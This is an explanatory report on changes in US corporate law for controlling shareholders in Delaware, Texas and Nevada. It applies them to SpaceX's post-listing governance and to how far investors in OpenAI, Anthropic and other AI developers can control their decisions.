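| Neither a committee nor outside shareholders | Founder must prove it was fair | Founder must prove it was fair |
| A committee only | Plaintiff can still try to prove it was unfair | No remedy |
| Outside shareholders only | Plaintiff can still try to prove it was unfair | No remedy |
| Both | Business judgment rule | No remedy |

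The table assumes that each approval was valid. Suppose instead that the committee's three members all approve, but one is the founder's old business partner. Under Match, the partner's presence invalidates the committee's approval, so the founder has to prove that the price and process were fair. A judge who values the pit at $40 million could order the founder to repay the difference.

Under the new law, the two other directors' votes are enough if the board had judged all three disinterested. The committee must also have had the power to negotiate and to reject the deal, known the material facts, and acted in good faith and without gross negligence. If these conditions are met, the judge does not decide whether $50 million was too much. A plaintiff would need to show that one of them was not met, for example because the founder hid an appraisal of $40 million from the committee.

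If the founder holds only 30 percent of the votes and has no right to choose most of the board, the purchase is not a controller's deal. If most of the directors are disinterested, they can approve it without forming a committee. If the founder instead buys out all the other shareholders, the deal needs both approvals, much as it would have in 2014.

None of this affects decisions in which the founder has no side interest, such as whether to sell a dangerous kiln.

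The change in the rules matters in the Meta case, where a committee negotiated the plan but outside shareholders did not vote on it. If the court treats the plan as a conflicted deal, the plaintiffs will have to discredit the committee before they can contest the plan's fairness, which Match did not require. Tony Xu's friendship with Zuckerberg is therefore important. The Cloudflare ruling suggests that the plaintiffs have a chance of discrediting the committee.

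### Why the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law

Clearway Energy, a power company, bought an interest related to an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder. The price was $107 million when a committee approved the deal and $117 million when it closed. Outside shareholders did not vote. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a Clearway shareholder, sued on the company's behalf six weeks after Senate Bill 21 became law.

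The deal had closed before the change, but the new rules applied to past deals unless a suit was under way by February 17, 2025. Rutledge therefore argued that the law violated the state's constitution, and the Court of Chancery asked the Delaware Supreme Court to decide.

Rutledge argued more broadly that Delaware's constitution protects the Court of Chancery's historic power to remedy breaches of fiduciary duty. In 1951 the state's Supreme Court protected that power after the legislature sent certain wives' claims for financial support to a family court that offered a weaker remedy.

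On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the comparison. Senate Bill 21 leaves these suits in the Court of Chancery, which still decides whether a controller followed the required steps. The legislature had only changed the rules that judges apply, as it had often done before. For example, after a 1985 ruling exposed directors to personal liability for gross negligence, legislators allowed company charters to excuse directors from damages. Rutledge's argument, if correct, would put that law in doubt too.

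Rutledge also argued that the legislature had taken away a claim he already had. The court replied that he could still sue, and that what he had lost looked less like a property right than an expectation that the old rules would continue. The court added that even if he had lost such a right, economic legislation needs only a reasonable connection to a permissible goal.

The narrower reading of the constitution is easier to defend, even though a shareholder may see little difference between losing access to a court and having a court that must rule against them. The broader reading would have made it hard for legislators to correct any judge-made rule about directors' duties.

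Scholars argued on both sides. Alon-Beck, An and colleagues (2025) backed Rutledge in *Brief of Amici Curiae Corporate Law Academics in Support of Appellant*. Their group included Charles Elson, who had warned that Google's shareholders might be selling their votes too cheaply. Another group defended the law's main provisions in the *Brief of Corporate Law Professors as Amici Curiae* (2025). The court ruled on whether the legislature could pass Senate Bill 21, not on whether the law was good for shareholders.

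### Control by contract after Moelis

A founder can also obtain control through a contract with the company. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement that required the board to get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking various actions. A pension fund sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down many of the terms because they took too much power from the board, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) describes. The company had not put these terms in its charter, where they could have been allowed.

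The Delaware General Assembly responded within five months with *Senate Bill No. 313*, which lets a company promise current or future shareholders that it will not do certain things, or will do them only with someone's consent. The company can also promise that its directors will act in specified ways. The board decides what the shareholder must give in return, which may be no more than taking or refraining from some action. A term is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter or would be illegal even if the charter contained it.

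This gives founders a second route to control that does not depend on their votes. Suppose Ostrander's founder plans to sell most of their stock. The board could first sign a contract requiring the company to get the founder's consent before it borrows money, sells a factory or appoints a chief executive. Shareholders would not need to vote on the contract, and the founder's veto could outlast their voting majority. An investor who wanted a veto over a risky product could use the same kind of contract.

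The new law took effect on August 1, 2024 and covered existing contracts but not lawsuits already under way. Fenwick's *Delaware Adopts Important Amendments to Its General Corporation Law* (2024) reports that various academics criticized the legislature's speed and warned of unintended consequences.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. The fund would normally have had three years from the signing to sue. That limit does not apply to terms a company could never lawfully adopt, but Moelis could have adopted these terms through its charter. The court did not decide whether the contract had taken too much power from the board. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), shareholders can still challenge how a founder uses such a contract in particular circumstances,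 even after the deadline for challenging the contract itself has passed.

### Texas limits who can sue

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025. Its sponsor, Bryan Hughes, wanted Texas to become "the corporate law capital of America" and noted that advisers often preferred Nevada because its corporate law was more developed.

A listed Texas company may now set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent of its shares, for anyone who brings a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent is $30 billion. Shareholders can combine their holdings, but they would probably need several large institutions to reach that amount. Delaware has no such minimum for ordinary derivative suits.

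A shareholder who can sue must also prove more in Texas than in Delaware. Texas law presumes that a listed company's directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and within the law. The plaintiff must rebut at least one of those presumptions and prove a breach that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. These rules also apply to conflicted deals. If Ostrander moved to Texas, a shareholder could lose a suit against its directors even after proving that they had carelessly overpaid for the founder's clay pit.

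A Texas company can also ask a court to confirm in advance that the members of a committee are independent. The committee can then review deals that nobody had planned when it was set up. Shareholders can take part in the hearing, and the court's finding is decisive unless someone later produces strong new facts. But a shareholder who challenges the committee's independence before there is a deal may have little idea which relationships will matter.

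The law also removes most emails and text messages from the records that shareholders can inspect. A listed company can refuse an inspection if it reasonably links the request to a current or expected derivative suit by the shareholder. A shareholder who sues can still seek evidence through the court.

Another Texas law, *S.B. No. 1057*, took effect in September 2025. It lets a listed company based in Texas amend its governing documents to require anyone making a shareholder proposal to hold $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the voting shares for at least six months. The proposer must also solicit the holders of 67 percent of the votes. At a company whose founder has 60 percent of the votes, a proposer could not reach 67 percent without soliciting the founder.

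These requirements do not apply to nominations for director. A large fund can easily meet the $1 million requirement, but it would prevent small investors from making most proposals like those for equal voting at Meta and Alphabet. Outside investors would then lose an inexpensive way to show that they object.

### Nevada narrows the controller's duty

Nevada's Assembly Bill 239, which took effect on May 30, 2025, defines a controlling shareholder as one with enough votes to elect at least a majority of the directors (Simpson Thacher, 2025). Delaware's test for a shareholder with a third of the votes still depends on who actually runs the company, but Nevada's does not. Supporters wanted a predictable rule, and a test based on votes is easier to apply.

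Under the law, a controlling shareholder's only fiduciary duty is not to use undue influence to make directors or officers breach their own duties. The controller breaches this duty only if it also gains a material financial benefit that the other shareholders do not share and that harms them. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Summer 2025 Corporate Communicator* (2025), a court presumes no breach if a committee of disinterested directors approved the deal.

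Suppose Ostrander's directors agree to overpay for the clay pit because they hope for seats on the boards of the founder's other companies. In Nevada, a suit against the founder would probably fail unless the founder had used that hope to pressure them. The loss is $9 million either way, but the founder's duty does not cover it if the directors acted on their own to please the founder.

Nevada legislators also want a specialist court to rival Delaware's. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada Legislature 2025* (2025) reports that this requires a constitutional amendment, which legislators must approve again in 2027 before voters decide in 2028.

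### Which companies have left Delaware?

Tesla, SpaceX and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Musk moved SpaceX and proposed Tesla's move after losing the trial over his Tesla pay. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, complained in 2025 that Delaware's courts had become unpredictable. TripAdvisor and Sphere Entertainment, which owns the Sphere arena in Las Vegas, moved to Nevada, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

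When TripAdvisor's directors decided to reincorporate the company in Nevada, they considered the greater protection from lawsuits they would have there. Most outside shareholders opposed the move, but the company's controller, Greg Maffei, had enough votes to approve it. Shareholders sued, and in February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the deferential business judgment rule. It found the benefit to Maffei and the directors speculative because they were not trying to escape any existing or threatened claim. A controller can therefore move a company to a more favorable state before a dispute arises, with little risk that a Delaware judge will examine whether the move was fair.

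All five companies have a controlling or unusually powerful shareholder, so they are not typical of Delaware companies and have the most to gain from weaker rules on controllers. Many more companies have stayed, but these departures caused concern in Delaware. Senate Bill 21 was intended partly to stem such moves, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Summary Recent Changes Delaware Nevada Texas Corporate Law*.

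### Does competition improve the law?

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that states were in a race to the bottom. Managers largely decide where a company incorporates, so a state that wants fees has a reason to please managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares when the law protects them poorly, so managers who need to raise money would choose states that protect shareholders well.

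Winter's reply is strongest when a company first sells its shares, because buyers can pay less if they dislike the law. It is weaker when a founder reincorporates an established company in another state, because existing shareholders have already paid and can sell only at a price that reflects the new law. A founder with a small stake bears little of any fall in the price and may gain much more from weaker limits on conflicted deals.

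Older evidence does not settle the argument. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies had a higher Tobin's q than comparable companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, which supports Winter's view. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found the advantage only at small companies, and only until 1996. Michal Barzuza and David Smith (2014) found that Nevada companies were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to later correct their published accounts. They suggested that companies prone to such problems choose Nevada for its lenient law, so the law may attract bad managers without making managers worse.

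Share prices around the 2025 changes would be hard to interpret. Delaware's bill was public for five weeks before it passed, so investors could adjust gradually as its chances improved. Prices would also combine two effects, so a company's shares might rise because it expects to spend less on lawsuits, even if its founder becomes freer to take from other shareholders.

Supporters of Senate Bill 21 can argue that it corrected a recent mistake. Match had required both approvals for ordinary conflicted deals, such as a lease or a supply contract, as well as for buyouts. Since a suit was hard to dismiss without both, shareholders' lawyers could win settlements even when a deal was fair. Bell and colleagues see the Tesla, Moelis and Rutledge rulings and the legislation as protecting Delaware's business-friendly reputation. The rulings are weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than the statutes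 are, because the court decided them on fairly narrow grounds: the available remedy, the timing of the suit and the legislature's powers.

The statutes fit Cary's account better. Within ten weeks of one another, all three states made it harder to hold controllers or directors liable. None strengthened shareholders' rights in any important way, as at least one might have if states were mainly competing to offer investors the best protection. Bloomberg Government's *Nevada’s Top Judge Calls for Plan to Craft Business Court Rules* describes Nevada and Texas as promising law friendlier to large technology companies and controlling shareholders.

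Delaware also applied its changes to deals that companies had already made. Investors who bought shares under the old rules had no chance to demand a lower price in return for weaker protection.

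## What can shareholders still do at SpaceX?

SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, combines nearly every protection that dual-class stock and Texas law offer a founder. It included an AI developer when it listed on the stock market in June 2026.

That developer is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and which Musk started as a separate company. xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk controlled all three companies, so he controlled both the buyer and the seller in each deal. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that SpaceX plans to build data centers in orbit. SpaceX's charter and bylaws now govern decisions about training or releasing Grok.

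### Votes

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk holds about 94 percent of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Published figures for his stake differ because they count different shares.

| Musk's stake | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, counting stock options he could exercise | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| Votes, without those options | – | 82.4% |
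| Economic stake, counting unearned performance shares | about 48% | about 46% |
| Economic stake, without them | about 42% | about 40% |

The 82.4 percent figure comes from the cover of the final prospectus, as transcribed in orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The other figures are taken or calculated from the ownership table in the June 3 filing.

Musk can already vote 1.3 billion performance shares that he has not yet earned, and they carry about a fifth of all the votes. About a billion of them depend on targets for SpaceX's market value and on a permanent Mars colony of a million people, according to *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (2026). The rest depend on market value and on building enormous data centers in space.

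Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, as long as a single Class B share exists. On a board of eight or nine, that means five directors. All shareholders vote together on the others, so Musk, with his majority of the votes, decides those seats too.

This arrangement lets Musk sell far more stock than Mark Zuckerberg could at Meta and still keep control. Other people own about 384 million Class B shares, and Musk needs to hold only slightly more than that, about 3 percent of the company, to keep choosing most of the board. His unearned shares alone exceed that number, so once his agreement not to sell expires in June 2027, he could sell every share he has earned and still choose most of the directors.

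### Dismissal

Meta's directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, although he could then replace them. SpaceX's other directors could not dismiss Musk even if they all voted to. Under the charter, he can be removed as chief executive, chairman or director only if holders of most of the Class B votes approve.

Two of those directors, Antonio Gracias and Ira Ehrenpreis, approved Musk's 2018 pay award at Tesla. Gracias also runs the investment firm Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX's audit committee will review new deals of this kind, and a member with an interest in a deal can't vote on it. But as a controlled company, SpaceX isn't required to have a majority of independent directors.

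### Proposals

SpaceX opted into the Texas limits on shareholder proposals. Its filing gives the minimum holding as 3 percent of the voting shares in one place and as $1 million of stock or 3 percent in another. The second version matches the Texas statute. Anyone making a proposal must also solicit holders of 67 percent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together have only about 18 percent, so none of them can make a proposal without asking for his support.

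Shareholder proposals have embarrassed Musk before. At Tesla, one from the wealth manager Newground won 49 percent of the vote in November 2025, according to Sen, Kerber and McGee.

### Lawsuits

SpaceX requires shareholders to hold 3 percent of its stock to bring a derivative suit, the highest minimum Texas allows. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Of the directors, senior executives and largest holders listed in the ownership table, only Musk and the funds that Gracias runs hold that much on their own. Both would be likely defendants in a suit over a deal with insiders. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX warns that more challenges are possible.

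The 3 percent rule does not apply to investors who sue over their own losses, for example because a company misled them. Suppose a false statement costs each of a million small shareholders $2,000, and a lawsuit costs $100,000. Together they have lost $2 billion, but none of them would sue alone. A class action lets one investor sue on behalf of all of them, but SpaceX's bylaws ban class actions and jury trials for shareholder disputes.

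The bylaws also limit where an investor can sue. A case must start in the Texas Business Court, a state court that opened in 2024. If a final ruling holds that the case doesn't belong there, it goes to binding arbitration, where private arbitrators decide it instead of a judge. If the courts won't enforce the arbitration clause, the case goes to the federal court in Houston or, failing that, to local state courts.

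This order matters because federal law gives only federal courts authority over claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main law against defrauding investors. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, argues in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that SpaceX sends these claims to the Business Court, a state court, knowing that they will end up in arbitration. There, the Federal Arbitration Act strongly supports a ban on class actions. SpaceX says the Business Court can hear the claims, but concedes that this is untested. Claims over false statements in the offering documents would stay in the Business Court, where investors have a better chance of overturning the ban.

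In *‘It’s crazy’*, Tully (2026) quotes a class-action lawyer who calls arbitration "a rigged fight" and objects that it leaves no appeal. But SpaceX's bylaws require a reasoned decision and allow a court to review it much as it would review a Texas civil judgment. It is unclear whether courts will review decisions that broadly, because federal arbitration law provides for much narrower review. A right of appeal also does little for small investors who can't afford to start a case.

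The ban could also be inconvenient for SpaceX. A class settlement ends every member's claim at once, but an arbitration binds only the person who brought it. If more than three similar claims arrive within three years, the first goes ahead while the rest wait, but its result doesn't bind the others. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect court challenges and think SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

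### Why regulators allowed the arbitration clause

A company can't sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect, and it normally asks the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to speed this up. For decades the SEC would not speed it up for a company that required its shareholders to arbitrate disputes. A lawyer writing in Consumer Finance Monitor recalls SEC staff making a savings bank remove a mandatory arbitration clause about thirty years ago.

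In September 2025 the SEC announced that clauses requiring shareholders to arbitrate their claims would no longer affect whether it lets a company's public offering proceed. It reasoned that the Supreme Court reads the Federal Arbitration Act as requiring courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly ordered otherwise, and that the SEC's job is to make companies disclose the clauses. It took no position on whether any particular clause is enforceable.

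SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy. Its move to Texas in 2024 helped, because Delaware doesn't let its companies require arbitration of internal disputes. Courts have not decided whether people agree to arbitrate just by buying shares on an exchange, or whether a ban on class actions is valid without an arbitration agreement.

### Who gets a business opportunity?

The duty of loyalty normally stops directors and officers from taking a business opportunity that belongs to their company. SpaceX's charter gives up the company's claim to many such opportunities when they come to a director, except those that reach the director "expressly and solely" through a role at SpaceX.

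That exception gives SpaceX limited protection, because Musk also runs Tesla and has several other companies. If the owner of a chip company offered to sell it to him without mentioning SpaceX, Musk could send the deal to Tesla or buy the company himself, even if SpaceX needed the chips. The charter also lets him compete with SpaceX. Delaware also permits such waivers, but they matter more when the founder has many other businesses.

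A merger with Tesla would be a much larger conflict of interest. In October 2026 Musk called it a good idea, and both companies formed special committees to review it, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk owned about 20 percent of Tesla in November 2025 and owns about 40 percent of SpaceX. With those stakes, merger terms that moved $10 billion of value from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's would cost him about $2 billion and gain him about $4 billion. Tesla's other shareholders therefore have more reason to worry about the price than SpaceX's do.

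### What the pension funds and Musk's admirers might fear

In May 2026 the California public employees' pension fund and the comptrollers of New York State and New York City wrote to Musk. Working from press reports, they called the planned terms the most favorable to management that any company had brought to American markets at this scale. Tully found that the filing published a week later contained every provision they had criticized.

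The Council of Institutional Investors, a group whose members include many public pension funds, followed with a longer letter on June 9. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) asks for one vote per share or, failing that, a sunset clause that takes effect within seven years. It also asks SpaceX for the following:

- a substantially independent board, with either an independent chair or a lead director who has real powers
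- no forced arbitration, no ban on class actions and no 3 percent threshold for derivative suits
- independent review of conflicts of interest and a narrower waiver of business opportunities

The Council also objected to how soon early investors could sell. Buyers can sue over false statements in the offering documents only if they can trace their shares to the offering, which becomes practically impossible once older shares mix with the new ones. Early investors usually wait 180 days, but SpaceX let many of them sell part of their holdings soon after its second-quarter results. Three days after the letter, SpaceX listed with its voting structure and arbitration clause in place.

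These objections may not persuade investors who think Musk should have a free hand. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel warn those investors that the person best able to make SpaceX valuable might not share the value fairly. Musk could award himself enormous pay or have SpaceX make deals that favor his other companies. He might also decline with age. He was 54 when SpaceX listed, and his control has no end date. If he died, it would presumably pass to heirs or trustees whom the prospectus does not name.

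Bebchuk and Kastiel repeat their warning about controllers with small stakes, since Musk could sell most of his stock and keep control. They also worry about how much attention he will give SpaceX, which has promised not to remove him without getting a commitment to any particular amount of his time.

The concern about Musk's time has the most evidence, since he spent months away from Tesla while he bought Twitter and later worked for the government. His stake is less of a worry for now, because his earned shares were worth about $600 billion in late November. The evidence on unfair deals is mixed. SpaceX and xAI bought about $650 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, which is modest for companies of this size, but they did so before SpaceX had public shareholders.

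### Why investors bought the shares

SpaceX argued in its filing that its takeover defenses would encourage bidders to negotiate with the board and might win shareholders better terms. It also said that Musk's large stake gives him a reason to help it succeed, and that losing him could seriously disrupt the company. Some buyers agreed. Joel Shulman, whose fund already owned SpaceX shares, told Sen and colleagues that he would rather have Musk in control.

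Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, noted that SpaceX would be such a large part of the market that other investors faced the same pressure that keeps fund managers invested in Meta and Alphabet.

The offering was the largest in history at the time. SpaceX priced its shares at $135, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. The banks running the sale used their full option to buy extra shares, so SpaceX sold 638.9 million shares and raised about $85.7 billion. *Everything You Need to Know About the SpaceX IPO* (Urwin, 2026) reports that the company's value passed $2 trillion at one point. By November 27 the shares had fallen to $127.44, about 6 percent below the offering price (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*, 2026).

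The terms were public before the sale, so the price may include a discount for weak shareholder rights. The discount is hard to measure because the price also reflects what investors expect from rockets, satellites and AI.

### Pressure from outside

Musk still needs the cooperation of people the charter does not bind. The government is a major customer through NASA, and SpaceX needs official permission to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. The limits on shareholder lawsuits don't apply to government agencies. But each agency has a narrow job, and a regulator that can refuse a launch license has no general power over the release of a Grok model. The government also relies on SpaceX's rockets, so a threat to cancel contracts is less believable.

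Lenders have less power over SpaceX than they did before the offering. SpaceX owed them $20 billion on a loan due in September 2027, and its credit agreements restrict dividends. The company lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the offering left it with roughly $90 billion in cash before the banks bought their extra shares, so lenders can't pressure it the way investors pressured Uber and WeWork.

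Key employees can act sooner. None has a fixed-term contract, and SpaceX warns that competition for AI engineers is intense. If many of them left over a dangerous model, they could delay it, which no outside shareholder can do. But those who stayed would probably agree with Musk.

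## What control do investors get in privately held AI developers?

Public investors in SpaceX had to accept its terms or not buy shares. Investors in a private company can bargain, because the company sells shares to a few of them at a time and usually needs their money. They get contracts that let them block certain decisions, but seldom a majority of the votes. The largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell those companies computing power.

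### The usual contracts

Venture capital firms invest in young private companies. Their American trade group, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), publishes model contracts that many deals start from.

Investors typically buy preferred stock, which has rights that common stock (ordinary shares) lacks. The main financial right is a liquidation preference, which means that if someone buys the company, preferred holders get their money back before common holders receive anything. Preferred holders can instead convert to common stock when that pays more.

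Preferred shareholders vote alongside other shareholders and also fill some board seats themselves. Under NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter, they elect one or more directors whom nobody else can remove without cause. NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* commits the shareholders who sign it to vote for particular directors, such as one chosen by the lead investor, one chosen by the founders, and the chief executive. If the chief executive loses that job, the signatories must also vote to remove them from the board. At SpaceX, by contrast, Elon Musk's own votes protect his positions as chief executive and director.

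Some investors send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Many also have information rights, which, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, mainly cover the company's finances and list of owners.

An investor can also pay in stages. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* now include terms for installments that depend on a date or a milestone. Paying this way gives an investor a good deal of influence until the last payment, and much less afterward.

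The strongest rights are usually the protective provisions, a list of actions that the company can't take without the preferred holders' consent. The model charter's list includes selling or closing the company, changing the charter, issuing shares that rank equally with or above theirs, borrowing above a set limit, and changing the size of the board, but nothing about products.

### Blocking a sale but not a model release

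Tarn, an invented AI developer, has 1,000 shares. Its founders and staff hold 820 common shares, and investors hold 180 preferred shares, 100 of which belong to a firm called Vale. Vale owns only 10 percent of Tarn but 56 percent of the preferred stock, so Tarn can't get the preferred holders' consent without it. A lead investor with less than half the preferred stock sometimes gets the same veto by asking for terms that require its consent, as Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* explains.

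Suppose a buyer offers $900 million for Tarn. Vale would take back its $100 million, since 10 percent of the price is only $90 million. The common holders would get $720 million. If Tarn stays independent, it is equally likely to be worth $1.5 billion or $180 million.

| Outcome | Vale | Founders and staff | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale now | $100 million | $720 million | $900 million |
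| Independence succeeds | $150 million | $1,230 million | $1,500 million |
| Independence fails | $100 million | nothing | $180 million |
| Average if independent | $125 million | $615 million | $840 million |

Vale blocks the sale, even though the gamble lowers Tarn's expected value. Vale's liquidation preference protects it if the gamble fails, and it shares in the gain if the gamble succeeds. The preference doesn't always lead Vale to favor risk. If Tarn were worth less than $180 million, Vale would want to sell quickly, while the founders would hold out for a recovery.

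Suppose Tarn's management wants to release a model that Vale considers dangerous. Vale's director can argue against it and vote no, but the other four directors can approve it. Vale has no veto as a shareholder because the charter's list doesn't mention releases. According to Business Law Today, preferred stock has only the special rights that the documents clearly express.

Vale could have asked for a veto over releases when it invested. The model charter's notes suggest adding to the decisions that need the consent of the investors' directors. These lists often include dismissing senior officers or entering a new line of business. Vale's director might therefore be able to stop Tarn from moving into robotics, but probably not from releasing a stronger version of its existing product. Requiring a director's consent also gives an investor less control than requiring a shareholder's, because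 Vale's director owes duties to Tarn and all its shareholders, while Vale itself can generally refuse consent for selfish reasons.

An investor's veto is worth less if a court will only award damages after the company ignores it. In a 2010 case that the model charter discusses, a Delaware judge declined to cancel notes that a company had issued without a preferred holder's required consent, partly because cancelling them might have bankrupted the company. The model charter therefore offers wording that makes an unapproved action void from the start. *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling* reports that the NVCA also revised its investor agreements after the 2024 Moelis ruling cast doubt on control by contract.

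### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when a nonprofit controlled it. OpenAI had just created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above the caps. By January 2025 Microsoft's cap was reportedly $92 billion, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator. That was about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed.

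A cap on returns gives an investor less reason to want risky growth, but only near the limit. An investor who has already received the full $92 billion gains nothing if a hasty release brings in more. OpenAI was losing money and was far from paying out that much, so the cap probably had little effect on what Microsoft wanted.

Microsoft's license was also limited to technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The limit was meant to keep a transformative technology out of one company's hands. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried it might declare AGI too early. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition changed. The news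 site The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. The limit then depended on whether OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

Microsoft had little formal power on OpenAI's board. One person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until 2023. After backing Sam Altman's return in November 2023, Microsoft became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. It gave up that role in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership, but the FTC notes that Microsoft expected to keep receiving information from OpenAI.

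Microsoft's contracts gave it more power than the seat did. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to reorganize in 2025, and the two companies signed new terms that October (OpenAI, 2025). They changed the terms again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | Earlier agreements | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | Capped profits | About 27% of the stock, worth $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |
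| License to models and products | Only for technology from before AGI | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | Payments no longer depend on it |
| OpenAI's payments from revenue | A fixed share | Until the panel confirms AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft only, later a right of first refusal | $250 billion more from Microsoft, no right of first refusal | Any provider, with Microsoft first in most cases |

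The percentage that OpenAI pays Microsoft is 20 percent of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

Microsoft swapped a capped claim for stock with no cap, and that stock was already worth more than the old maximum. OpenAI gained too, because Microsoft lost its exclusivity. But OpenAI's board gave up the power to end Microsoft's license by declaring AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights extend to model weights, the trained numbers that let their holder run a model. If OpenAI's board withdrew a model as too dangerous, Microsoft might still have a right to use it. The agreement requires "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, but the announcement doesn't define them.

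### SoftBank's deadline

In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due at first. SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its reorganization by the end of the year. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* puts the possible reduction at $10 billion, perhaps because it counts only SoftBank's own money, not its co-investors'.

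OpenAI was free to keep its old structure, but doing so would have been very expensive. The deadline also helped Microsoft, which could delay its approval as the date approached, and it won several concessions. OpenAI finished the reorganization in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December, by which time it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. SoftBank's condition had influenced OpenAI's whole legal structure, which is more than a shareholder could ordinarily do with 11 percent of the votes.

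### Large stakes without votes at Anthropic

By early 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google more than $2.5 billion. Both reportedly held non-voting shares. The two companies still don't vote on general matters now that Anthropic is listed, although *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent.

Other investors in Anthropic did get a say before the listing. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a board seat the company created in 2023 for investors from its third major funding round, called Series C, and later rounds. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held the seat.

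For a time this director had more influence than a single vote would give her. Under earlier charters, certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed either her approval or that of 61 percent of the directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, was gaining the right to elect three of five directors, as AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* explains. Three of five is only 60 percent, so the trust's directors could not make a listed decision by themselves, even with a majority of the board. On a board of seven, a majority of four would also fall short, at 57 percent.

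This rule could have mattered a great deal if the secret list included dismissing the chief executive, though it looks like an ordinary investor protection. Anthropic dropped the rule in a charter it adopted in September 2026. The charter kept a milder protection, under which certain investors receive compensation in shares if Anthropic issues some kinds of stock without the director's approval.

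### When founders have the stronger position

Some AI founders have more control than their investors. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Press reports said she had one more board vote than the total number of directors. On a board of five, she would have six votes and the other four directors would have four in total. The founding team's shares reportedly carried 100 votes each, and Murati could vote them by proxy.

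Delaware law allows a charter to give one director extra votes. This is stronger control than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, where the other directors can outvote him. But it doesn't prevent people from leaving, and two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

The founder's voting terms at Safe Superintelligence are less well known. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started the company in 2024 and planned to release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at about $32 billion in spring 2025. Meta reportedly tried to buy it that year and Sutskever refused. That suggests investors could not or would not force a sale, but it doesn't show whether he relied on extra votes, a friendly board or the company being worth little without him.

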